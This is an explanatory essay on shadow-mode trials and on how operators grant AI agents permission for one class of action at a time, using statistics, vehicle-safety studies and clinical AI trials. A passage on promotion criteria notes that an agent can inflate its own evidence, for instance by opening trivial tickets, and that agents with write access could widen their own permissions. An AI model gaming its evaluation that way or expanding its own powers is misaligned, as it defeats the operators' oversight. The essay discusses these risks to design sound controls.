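Each multiplier is the probability of that result at the good rate divided by its probability at the unacceptable rate. A clean case is slightly more likely at the good rate, and a failure is ten times less likely. If the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 or worse, the score's expected value stays at or below 1 however long the run lasts, so the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

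With no failures, the agent passes after about 33,300 cases, compared with 30,000 for the fixed test. Each failure adds about 25,600 cases, so an agent with one failure passes after about 58,900 instead of 47,000. In return, the operator can stop at any time, and can fail the agent if the score drops to 1/20, which would happen with two failures in the first 17,900 cases. The test still assumes independent cases, so groups of similar requests need the same correction as before.

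### What resets the count

All these counts assume that the agent and its work stay the same.

| Change | What to count again | What may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Everything | Recorded inputs and the reviewers' verdicts on them |
| New prompt | Everything, because one added sentence can affect unrelated decisions | The same |
| New or altered tool | Cases that could involve the tool, plus a sample of the others | Results for the others, if the sample shows no change |
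| New or newly promoted teammate | Cases that the two agents share | Results for work the teammate doesn't affect |
| Different inputs, such as a new product line or email format | The affected kinds of case | The other quotas |

The company that hosts a language model may update it without the shop noticing, so the shop should fix the version if it can.

Discarding all the old evidence can be wasteful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much to keep when a self-driving car has driven safely through a winter and is about to operate in the same city in summer. In their example, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 traffic scenarios in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. Under the least favourable beliefs consistent with those figures, 1,000 failure-free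 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

The figure of 120 depends on the assessor's 90% confidence and assumes that the software hasn't changed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) also considers a new version of a car. Even with 69 million fatality-free miles on the old version and 80% confidence that the new one was safer, the new version still needed a great deal of driving of its own.

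After a change to the system, a shadow run can recover some of its evidence with less work than a road test. The shop can replay its judged cases through the new version, keep the old verdict wherever the decision is the same, and send only the changed decisions to reviewers. This works less well if the shop wrote the new prompt to fix mistakes in those same cases, because the agent will then do better on them than on new ones. The new version therefore still needs a fresh live run, though perhaps a shorter one. Repeated resets also bring back the problem of repeated chances, since one version will eventually get through 30,000 cases by luck even if none of the fixes changes anything that matters.

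### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher.

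| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than people's, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

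A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years for the 275 million miles and about 500 years for the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone.

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk, that the car and its surroundings never change, and that the human death rate is a known, fixed number. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that the last assumption is wrong and makes their figures too low. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that conditions change but defends their conclusion. Changing conditions are unlikely to make inadequate evidence adequate.

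Derek Jones had asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show *before* putting so many cars on the road. Shadow mode seems to avoid this problem, because customers can drive the cars while the software only observes.

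### Tesla's shadow fleet

In October 2016, Tesla announced that every new car would carry self-driving hardware and run the software in shadow mode, recording when it might have avoided or caused an accident (Chapman, 2016, *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*). Elon Musk, the chief executive, hoped to show regulators a statistically significant amount of data in the software's favour. At that point, he said, Tesla could let the software act.

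Automotive Testing Technology International reported in February 2018 on a letter from Tesla to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features in shadow mode, and that it could draw on billions of miles of driving data. The features ran in the background without operating the controls, and Tesla compared them with its existing driver assistance and with what drivers did. Tesla tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads between November 30, 2016, and December 1, 2017, the period the letter covered.

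Billions of miles would be more than enough for the first row of Kalra and Paddock's table, but in shadow mode they measure exposure, meaning the situations the software has encountered. They don't provide closed-loop evidence, because the software's decisions never moved the car, so they can show how often the software proposes something bad in situations human drivers created but not how often it would crash.

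Tesla's 2026 evidence for European regulators comes mainly from cars that the software was driving. Its *Article 39* dossier concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver watches and remains responsible. The system drove nearly 2 billion miles in North America in 2025. Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on road type, than when people drove Teslas themselves with active safety features such as automatic braking. The eight studies in the dossier's overview don't include the shadow-mode comparison that Musk described.

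This evidence is closed-loop only until the driver takes over, and the collision rate measures the software and driver together. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. Tesla says it compared similar types of road but could not adjust the fleet-wide figures for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If people switch the system off in heavy rain, manual driving will look more dangerous than it is.

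The European figures are much smaller. Tesla's engineers drove more than 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. By the rule of three, the true collision rate could be as high as 1 in 264,000 miles, or 378 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure for reported crashes by American drivers was 190 per 100 million miles. The comparison is rough because the definitions and countries differ, but a clean record of this length can't show that the system matches even an average driver. The European test cars drove only 41,616 miles on small local roads in 2025.

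Tesla also reports more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with no safety-critical events. If the tests were independent, the upper bound on the rate of such events would be about 1 in 77,000 tests. But the cars pass the same junctions repeatedly, so the tests are probably equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

### Confidence from past safe operation

Operators can let a system act without first proving that it will be safe for its whole life. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how much more a system can do, given its safe operation so far, before the chance of an accident becomes too high. They call this amount the confidence horizon.

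The calculation starts with P, the assessor's confidence before operation that the system has no dangerous fault. If it has one, its failure rate is unknown, so the method assumes the worst possible rate. A very dangerous system would probably have had an accident already, while one with an extremely rare fault will probably get through the next period too. The worst case lies between them. If x is the chance that the faulty system would have survived the past period, and the next period is k times as long, then

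chance of an accident = (1 − P)(x − xᵏ⁺¹) / [P + (1 − P)x]

and the assessor uses the x that makes this largest. With P at 90% and k at 5, the worst x is about 0.70 and the chance of an accident is about 6%. A year of safe operation therefore supports 94% confidence in the next five, if the amount of work per year stays the same.

| Length of the next period, compared with the past one | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
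|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |

The horizon is measured in work done, so it gets shorter in calendar time if the operation expands. A fleet that grows by the same number of cars each month needs only about 1.45 times as long as the past period to do five times as much driving. A single accident eliminates this confidence.

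The result depends heavily on P. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of new airliner types have an accident in at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have one in every 100 flights. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10%. Bishop and colleagues think a high P is plausible for simple, thoroughly checked safety mechanisms, but generally not for complex machine-learning systems. For machine-learning systems, they suggest using confidence that the failure rate is below some very low figure, but this works only over a limited period. A shop might justify a high P for ten lines of code that block refunds above $20, but it would struggle to justify one for the language model that handles the refunds.

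Both calculations also make assumptions that a shadow run breaks.

| Assumption | Kalra and Paddock | Bishop and colleagues | In a shadow run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system was in control | Yes | Yes | False |
| Future cases resemble past ones | Yes | Yes | Doubtful once the system acts, because its actions change the cases |
| Observers know when a failure has occurred | Yes | Yes | Only as far as reviewers can judge proposals that nobody carried out |
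| Cases are independent | Yes | Yes, as an approximation | Often false, but operators can partly correct for it |
| The system and its use stay the same | Yes | Yes | True only between changes |
| The assessor has some confidence beforehand | No | Yes | The run can help to supply it |

Past operation in Bishop and colleagues' formula should therefore start when the system first acts and exclude time in shadow mode. The shadow run can still raise P, but the assessor has to judge by how much because no formula gives the increase. For example, if a shadow run and other tests raised an assessor's P for a tightly limited system from 50% to 82%, a first month of safe live operation would support 95% confidence in safe operation for the whole of the next month, instead of only about the next six days.

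## Deciding which actions to grant

After 30 clean days, the shop in the earlier example has 28,500 refunds under $100 on record and only 60 over $1,000. It can decide on each class of action separately. With a single decision for the whole refund agent, it would either let the agent issue large refunds based on the record of small ones or hold back small refunds because it knows too little about large ones.

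### One class of action at a time

Different classes of action need different skills as well as different amounts of evidence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that evidence of good analysis isn't evidence that an agent can act alone. For example, the refund agent might correctly calculate that a customer is owed $18 but pay it twice because the first attempt timed out. The shadow log could contain 10,000 correct refund amounts and no timeouts.

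The same paper defines promotion as any change that allows at least one consequential request the old limits would have stopped. Under this definition, raising a limit from $20 to $25 and dropping an approval step are both promotions.

Average accuracy across all classes of action can hide frequent errors in a dangerous class. If an agent makes 900 lookups, adds 90 notes and deletes 10 accounts, and five of the deletions are wrong, its overall accuracy is 99.5% even though half of its deletions are wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes "floors", pass-or-fail conditions that a high average cannot offset.

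A class has to be narrow enough that its cases carry similar risks and wide enough to fill a quota. "Refunds" is too wide, but "refunds under $20, to the card that paid, on orders delivered in the last 30 days" is about right. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on software that checks what coding agents do, ties each permission to a target as well as an action. The same add-on can have full permission to write documentation in one code repository but never be allowed to read a file of passwords. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and doesn't count evidence from one class toward another. This is a safe default, but probably too strict, since an agent that misreads delivery dates will misread them in every class.

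Limits also have to cover totals. An agent limited to $20 per refund can settle a $60 claim with three refunds, so the shop needs a cap per order and per day.

A team of agents can do things that none of its members can do alone. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, a second that builds a transaction and a third that submits it. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, therefore treats a team of agents as one system for authorisation. An agent that takes on a task from another may use only the permissions that both hold. The shop can follow this advice and still decide on each class of action separately, as long as its list includes the actions that take several agents.

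### How much proof each class needs

The standard of proof depends on how much of the harm people can undo and how far it spreads before they notice. For ordinary losses, the shop can calculate it:

highest tolerable failure rate = acceptable loss per month / (actions per month × loss per failure)

Suppose that each month the shop expects 12,000 refunds of up to $20 and can accept losing $240 to serious mistakes. The highest tolerable rate of serious mistakes is 240/(12,000 × 20), or 1 in 1,000. If the agent also sends 12,000 emails a month, and a seriously wrong one costs $200 in broken promises, the highest tolerable rate for emails with the same budget is 1 in 10,000, so they need about ten times as many clean cases.

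The loss per failure is the damage that remains after people correct the mistake. If the shop holds each refund for an hour and catches half the mistakes in that time, the tolerable failure rate doubles to 1 in 500. Making an action easier to undo often takes less work than collecting more evidence about it. An agent that hides a record instead of deleting it needs a much shorter shadow run.

The loss per failure is higher when an action affects more people. A wrong refund affects one customer, but a wrong line in the refund policy affects everyone until somebody spots it, so the loss has to include all of them.

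Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility. The table groups some of these classes and adds a standard of proof that an organization might reasonably set.

| Action | Reversibility, according to Hsu and colleagues | A reasonable standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Read or analyse | Not applicable | Checks of privacy and system load |
| Draft or recommend | Fully reversible | Accuracy close to the staff's |
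| Write an internal note | Reversible | The same, plus a list of who or what reads the note |
| Make a limited transaction | Partially reversible | A failure rate within the loss budget |
| Contact someone outside | Hard to reverse | A stricter rate, because the loss is larger |
| Move funds | Irreversible | A person's approval each time |
| Change access rights or create other agents | Irreversible or amplifying | A person's approval, however good the record |

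"Reversible" here means that someone can restore the record, but doing so may not undo the action's effects. If the replacement agent reads a wrong note and ships a kettle, deleting the note won't reverse the shipment.

Actions in the last row need special care because they can widen the agent's own powers. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run computing jobs. The agents can edit files in a user's project folders freely, but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, since a change there could alter their permission settings.

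The formula is unsuitable for a loss that would ruin the operator or injure someone, because an acceptable average loss can't undo the first failure. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* always requires approval for 13 classes of action, including deleting repositories and using stored passwords. The paper's reason is that a clean record doesn't make an unrecoverable action recoverable.

A low failure rate per action can also be misleading over a long period. At a rate of 0.5%, an agent that acts 1,000 times will make about five mistakes on average and has a 99.3% chance of making at least one. An operator who can't accept even one such mistake a year has to set the acceptable failure rate based on how many actions the agent will take that year.

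### Criteria for promotion

A class of actions should pass every test below before the agent gets permission to perform it. Letting a high score on one test offset a failure on another would bring back the problem with averages.

| Criterion | What counts as passing | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every quota is full, and the run included known busy and quiet periods | Redrawing the class until the hard cases fall outside it |
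| Adjudicated accuracy | In every segment, blind reviewers find the agent as accurate as the incumbent, within a margin set beforehand | Choosing the segments after seeing the results |
| Severe wrong proposals | No more than the number allowed beforehand, each with a known cause | Relabelling severe mistakes as minor |
| Joint conflicts | A rate below the limit, in cases where two agents could have conflicted | Including cases where they couldn't |
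| Upper bound on failure | A 95% bound below the tolerable rate, after a correction for similar cases | Counting unreviewed cases as clean, or stopping on a good day |
| Speed and cost | Answers in time, at a lower cost than the incumbent's, including checking | Reporting the typical delay and omitting the worst |
| Verified block | Attempts to exceed the proposed limits fail, and the target system's records confirm it | Testing with an engineer's credentials instead of the agent's |
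| Tested rollback | Ordinary staff undo a sample of actions within a set time | Rehearsing one easy case with an expert present |
| Named owner | One person who can stop the agent signs for it, and has a deputy | Naming a committee |
| Expiry date | Permission ends on a date, or after a listed change, unless the owner renews it | Renewing automatically |

Escalation complicates the coverage test. If the agent hands 30% of requests to staff and is right on 99% of the rest, it may have kept only the easy ones. That is acceptable if it will hand over the same kinds of request once it can act. But the shop then relies on the agent to judge which requests are easy, so reviewers have to check those judgements too.

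An agent can also affect its own score. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that a promotion test is not a security control if the agent can produce the evidence it needs to pass. An agent with permission to open tickets could fill a quota with trivial ones. An agent that splits every complaint into three tickets would have the same effect, even without intending to cheat. The shop should count only cases that arrived from outside and record them in a log the agent can't write to.

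A team that has spent a year building an agent will be tempted to choose segments that make it look good or to judge a severe mistake too leniently. The World Economic Forum asks for one person who answers for the agent's results and another who accepts the risk and approves any expansion. The second person should gain nothing from a launch. In a small business, this might be the owner's accountant.

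### A worked promotion sheet

Suppose the shop has run three agents together in shadow mode for 60 days. The new account agent handles changes to customers' accounts. For each agent, the shop is considering one class of action to allow without approval.

| Criterion | Refund agent: refund up to $20 to the card that paid | Replacement agent: send a replacement worth up to $50 | Account agent: permanently delete an account after an emailed request |
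|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 24,000 proposals, quota full | 3,600 proposals, quota full | **Fails:** 180 proposals, quota 30,000 |
| Accuracy in the worst segment | Agent 96%, staff 96% | Agent 97%, staff 95% | Agent 98%, staff 98% |
| Severe wrong proposals | 1 in 8,000 judged (1 allowed) | None in 3,600 judged | None in 180 judged |
| Joint conflicts (limit 0.5%) | 3 in 2,000 shared cases | **Fails:** 70 in 2,000 shared cases | None found |
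| Upper bound on failure | 1 in 1,270 (limit 1 in 1,000) | 1 in 970 (limit 1 in 500) | **Fails:** 1 in 60 (limit 1 in 10,000) |
| Speed and cost per case | 40 seconds, $0.30 (staff $1.50) | 55 seconds, $0.40 (staff $2.00) | 50 seconds, $0.30 (staff $2.50) |
| Verified block | Payment system refused $20.01 and a different card | Warehouse system refused a $51 item | **Fails:** the agent's key can delete any account |
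| Tested rollback | Staff cancelled 50 of 50 test refunds during a one-hour hold | Staff stopped 20 of 20 parcels before collection | **Fails:** none exists |
| Named owner | Customer service manager | Warehouse manager | **Fails:** the head of accounts declined to sign |
| Expiry date | 90 days, or any change of model, prompt or tools | To be set on promotion | None |
| **Decision** | **Grant** | **Defer** | **Refuse** |

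Reviewers judged 8,000 refunds and found one severe mistake, a refund to a customer whose bank had already returned the money but whose notice from the bank had arrived a day late. Because some of the refunds came from the same faulty batches, the 8,000 are equivalent to about 6,000 independent cases. This gives an upper bound on the rate of severe mistakes of 4.74/6,000, or about 1 in 1,270. At that rate, the shop would lose up to $190 a month, within its $240 budget.

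In all three conflicts, the agent proposed a refund for a customer and staff then sent a replacement. The upper bound on the conflict rate is about 0.4%, just under the limit. This figure probably overstates the problem, because staff would usually see a live refund on the order.

The replacement agent passes every test of its own work, but in 70 cases it proposed to replace an item that the refund agent proposed to refund, and neither agent checked for the other's proposal. Either agent could have been granted its action first while the other waited. The shop chose refunds because there are more of them.

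When a team defers granting an action, it lists what would change the decision. Here, the agents have to reserve an order before compensating anyone, and the shop has to run the replacement agent in shadow mode again, alongside the live refund agent. About 33 shared cases arrive each day. To show that the conflict rate is below 0.5%, the shop needs 600 shared cases with no conflicts, which takes 18 days, or 950 with one conflict, which takes about four weeks. The shop also has to recheck the refund agent, because the reservation step changes that agent's work too.

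The account agent is as accurate as the staff, and reviewers found no severe mistake. But at three requests a day, collecting 30,000 clean cases would take 27 years, and a deleted account still couldn't be restored. The shop therefore refuses to let the agent delete accounts. It could instead let the agent suspend an account for 14 days, after which a person deletes it. Suspension would be a new class of action, with a rollback, a looser limit and a quota of cases the shop might be able to fill.

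### What published schemes require

The published schemes generally require an agent to earn autonomy through its record, but not all of them include shadow mode. Under the World Economic Forum's playbook, an agent goes straight from a sandbox to live operation with tight limits, so a fault in the live data would show up only once the agent could act. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists three common forms of oversight, none of which is shadow mode: approval before an action, review after it, and escalation when something looks risky.

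*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) starts with shadow mode, followed by a trial stage in which people review every result. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also begins with an observe-only stage for each skill. The agent can leave that stage after a set number of sessions if a person authorises it, while every later promotion also requires evidence of competence. This lighter test is reasonable only if the next stage gives the agent very little power.

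*Soei* (2026) proposes granting coding agents each level of autonomy for one class of task at a time, starting with suggestions that people apply themselves.

| Scheme | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Evidence and signatures for release and for every expansion, with an approver for each consequential action | The numbers, which depend on a risk tier that the company assigns |
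| Hsu and colleagues | Stated limits, pass-or-fail floors, an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel the approval | The choice of controls |
| *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* | Records of agreement with people, overrides, abstentions, incidents, speed, cost and coverage | All thresholds, deliberately, because they differ by field |
| *The Digital Apprentice* | A person's authorisation, and evidence after the first stage | What an agent must show while it only observes |
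| *Soei* | Scores that meet a target on a fixed set of tests, with some errors ruled out entirely | The targets |
| Koch and Wellbrock | 25 days for a prototype and shadow mode, 15 days with approval, then a decision | What counts as "acceptable" quality |
| *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* | A number of clean runs that depends on the tolerable failure rate | The tolerable rate |

Surveys offer little more guidance. Qi and colleagues compare eight surveys of trustworthy AI, including their own, and mark only theirs as giving explicit guidance on which measurements to base a release decision on.

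#### Evidence and convention

If the cases are independent, the upper bound follows mathematically from the number of clean cases. Most other numbers in these schemes are conventions, including the 95% confidence level, which the promotion sheet also uses, and the sheet's 90-day expiry and 0.5% limit on conflicts. Koch and Wellbrock based their 90-day plan on other people's studies and did not test it in the field.

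*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes software that lets an agent act alone, in the classes of action that allow it, after ten clean approvals in a row. According to the paper, the number ten was simply chosen. Ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. To give thresholds a better basis, the paper calculates how many clean runs are needed for each tolerable failure rate.

| Tolerable failure rate | Example | Clean runs needed | Average approvals needed to get there |
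|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Writing documentation | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | Running ordinary commands | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | Changing business logic | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | None assigned | 598 | 3,807 |

The software still used ten for every class when the paper came out.

The last column is much larger than the one before it because each rejection resets the count to zero. But its figures are for an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, and such an agent shouldn't pass easily. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5% would need only about 69 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row, so the rule delays a good agent only modestly. The rule's greater weakness is that a bad agent also passes eventually, as it would under any count that restarts after a failure.

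The tolerable rates in the first column are the paper's suggestions. An operator has to choose its own, and the loss formula above is one way to do so.

### The dispute over waiting

Sources disagree on whether an agent should spend weeks proposing actions that nobody carries out. Koch and Wellbrock call shadow mode "the most important discipline" in their plan because it exposes missing data, fragile connections and needless escalations before the agent can do harm. The World Economic Forum advises companies to start with work in which mistakes are minor and reversible, so they can learn in real conditions and see benefits within weeks. Neither source has measured whether its approach leads to better results.

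The best reason to wait is that a shadow run can find a disastrous fault with almost no harm to anyone. The Toronto model flagged every kidney in its first silent trial, and no patient's treatment changed as a result. If doctors had been acting on its output, the same fault could have led to needless tests and made them distrust the model. Hsu and colleagues also warn that a serious failure at one bank could push regulators into a crude response that holds back useful agents run by other operators.

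Waiting also does harm when the agent is better than the current process. In the earlier example, the agent was right in 933 of 1,000 requests and the staff in 903. At 1,000 requests a day, a 60-day shadow run would leave customers with about 1,800 more wrong decisions than if the agent had acted from the start. In a hospital, the extra errors might include missed infections.

Shadow mode doubles running costs mainly when the incumbent is software and both versions run at once. When the incumbent is a person, the agent's computing may cost little compared with wages, and review is usually the larger expense. If two reviewers each spend a minute per case on 8,000 of the shop's refund cases, at $30 an hour, review costs $8,000, while the agent's computing for all 24,000 proposals might cost about $3,000.

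#### What supervised action teaches

Critics of waiting are also right that supervised action can reveal things that shadow mode would not, however long it ran, such as how customers respond when the agent asks for a photograph.

Human approval is less dependable than it looks. According to Jarmak, people check an AI's work less when checking takes more effort. She describes an experiment with 199 people by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which making people stop and think reduced their acceptance of the AI's wrong answers, though the most effective methods were the least popular. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by what its approvers actually do. If the log shows them accepting everything by reflex, the agent is already working with little supervision.

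Even the record of approvals is ambiguous. Koch and Wellbrock note that a very low override rate can mean either that the agent is excellent or that people have stopped checking. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* adds that clean runs under approval may partly reflect the skill of the reviewer, who is gone after promotion. Hsu and colleagues suggest planting harmless but wrong proposals, which the system intercepts, and counting how many the approvers catch. If they catch 6 out of 20, their approvals are weak evidence. A shadow run with blind reviewers measures the agent's own judgement more cleanly.

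#### When each side is right

A rough calculation can help to settle the matter for one class of action. Further shadow time is worth its cost if

chance of a serious fault × damage before live checks would catch it > cost per day × days of waiting

Keeping small refunds in shadow mode costs the shop about $660 a day, made up of $480 in lost savings (400 refunds at $1.20 each) and about $180 for computing and review. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a gross fault that would wrongly pay 30% of refunds, at $15 each, for a week before anyone noticed. The damage would be $12,600, so the expected loss is 20% of that, or $2,520, which is about the cost of four days in shadow mode.

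By this measure, 60 days in shadow mode was far too long for refunds alone. The shop kept the refund agent there that long only because it was testing all three agents together, at a cost of nearly $40,000. It could have let the agent issue real refunds much earlier, under a low daily cap, and collected the rest of its evidence from those.

The answer reverses if a fault could cost $2 million and has a 5% chance of existing. The expected damage is then $100,000, which equals the cost of about 150 days of shadow running at the same daily rate. The formula assumes that the shadow run would find the fault. It probably won't find a fault that lies in how customers react to the agent, so the time would be wasted.

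Keeping a system in shadow mode makes most sense when mistakes would be serious or permanent, when live monitoring would be slow to detect them, and when cases arrive fast enough to keep the shadow run short. Letting the system act early makes more sense when staff can undo a mistake within hours, when the current process is performing badly, or when the main uncertainty is how people will respond. For actions that are rare and irreversible, such as deleting accounts, neither approach produces enough evidence, so a person should keep approving each one. *PegasusAI Studio* has a level at which its agents could act without confirmation, but its developers have not moved any class of action to it.

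Model replacements can also limit how long a shadow run lasts. If the vendor replaces the language model every three months and each new model resets the count, a run that needs four months will never finish.

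## The first actions, and taking permission back

Once the shop lets its refund agent pay up to $20, customers react to what the agent does, staff react to what it writes, and the other agents react to the changes it makes. None of these reactions occurs in shadow mode. An operator can introduce them gradually by first making the agent's advice visible, then letting it act with approval, and then letting it take limited actions without approval.

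| Step | What to measure | What misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decisions and results with and without the advice, and how often people follow it when it is wrong | Acceptance rates and satisfaction |
| Action after approval | The share of wrong proposals that approvers catch, and what the agent does after a refusal | Approval by reflex |
| Limited action | Customers' results, changes in the cases that arrive, mistakes caught in time, work left for staff | Low caps, close supervision and results that arrive late |

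Not every system should go through all three. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) write in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that human review may remain the right arrangement for many medical uses.

### Advice that people see

People may ignore the advice. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used 19.4% of the replies an AI system drafted to patients' messages. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read.

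The opposite problem, trusting the system too much, is harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. A real product that was wrong this often would probably lose its users' trust, so the figures may overstate the problem. But a good shadow run could build the same trust as those first ten suggestions if staff hear about it before they start using the system.

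Doctors also miss mistakes in text. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to the medical news service Epocrates, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

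A high acceptance rate therefore can't show that advice is good. If q is the share of advice that is right, and people accept a share a of the right advice and a share b of the wrong advice, then

acceptance rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose an agent is right 97% of the time, and staff accept 98% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. They accept about 96% of its answers overall. If the agent is right only 90% of the time, and staff still accept 98% of its right answers but now accept 80% of its wrong ones, the overall acceptance rate is also about 96%. However, the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted rises from 0.6% to 8%.

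### Hiding the advice at random

The strongest way to measure the effect of a system's advice is to randomize, case by case, whether staff see it. The system processes every case, but staff see its output in only half of them. The other half show what the system would have advised and what staff did without that advice.

Running the system silently in that half, instead of switching it off, reduces the number of patients the comparison needs. Suppose a hospital alert fires for 10% of patients and reduces a complication among them from 20% to 15%. The other 90% have a complication rate of 2% either way. Across all patients, the rate falls from 3.8% to 3.3%, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 21,500 patients in each half. The silent log identifies the patients for whom the alert would have fired, so the comparison can include only flagged patients. It then needs about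 900 of them in each half, drawn from about 9,000 patients per half.

This design can make the advice look less useful than it is, because doctors learn from the alerts. A doctor who has seen ten alerts about missed anaemia may start checking for it in the silent cases too. Randomising doctors instead of cases reduces this problem, but the trial then needs more patients because those of the same doctor resemble each other.

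#### The Penda Health study

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, randomised clinicians rather than cases, but kept a silent arm. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's tool, AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they wrote them. It showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but they could still disregard it.

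From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the others, the tool ran in what Penda also called shadow mode. The analysis covers 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who saw the alerts and 18,990 visits to 49 who didn't.

| Measure | Tool silent | Tool visible |
|---|---|---|
| Visits whose first check was red, late in the study | 45–50% | 35% |
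| Visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, late in the study | 40% | 20% |
| Diagnostic errors, from March 1 | Baseline | 16% fewer |
| Treatment errors, from March 1 | Baseline | 13% fewer |
| Median time with the clinician | 13.0 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Patients who didn't feel better after eight days | 4.3% | 3.8% (could be chance) |

In the first month, unresolved red alerts were about as common among clinicians who saw the alerts as among those in the silent group, who didn't, so the visible alerts were changing little. Penda found that the tool was answering too slowly and that clinicians often ignored it. Penda then sped up the tool, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the visible group and stayed at 40% in the silent one. Without the silent group, Penda could not have ruled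 out that the share fell because patients had become easier to treat.

The first row of the table shows that clinicians learned to avoid triggering alerts. This is good for patients, but it makes comparing only flagged cases less reliable. Korom and colleagues report 32% fewer diagnostic errors among visits with a relevant red alert. But the alerts had already changed which visits were flagged red, so the flagged visits in the two groups were no longer comparable. Comparing all visits is more reliable.

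The error counts come from 108 doctors who rated 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The doctors judged only the written record. Clinicians who saw the alerts wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff helped write the paper.

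A silent arm raises an ethical problem because clinicians can't see alerts that might help a patient. A young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the hidden tool had raised several red alerts. In the visible group, an infant died after red alerts recommended oxygen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable. An operator should therefore name someone who may pass on urgent alerts and decide beforehand what evidence would end the silent arm.

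### Accurate advice that helps nobody

*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that a medical AI system affects patients by changing decisions, so hospitals should evaluate it as an intervention. The system helps a patient only if its output is right, somebody sees the output and acts differently because of it, and the different action helps. The paper still recommends a silent trial, but such a trial tests only whether the output is right.

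One example is a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap electrical recording of the heart. Doctors normally confirm the disease with an ultrasound scan. If the model reads only the recordings of patients already booked for a scan, it may spare some of them the scan, but it can't find patients whom doctors have missed. The benefit depends on where the hospital uses the model as well as its accuracy.

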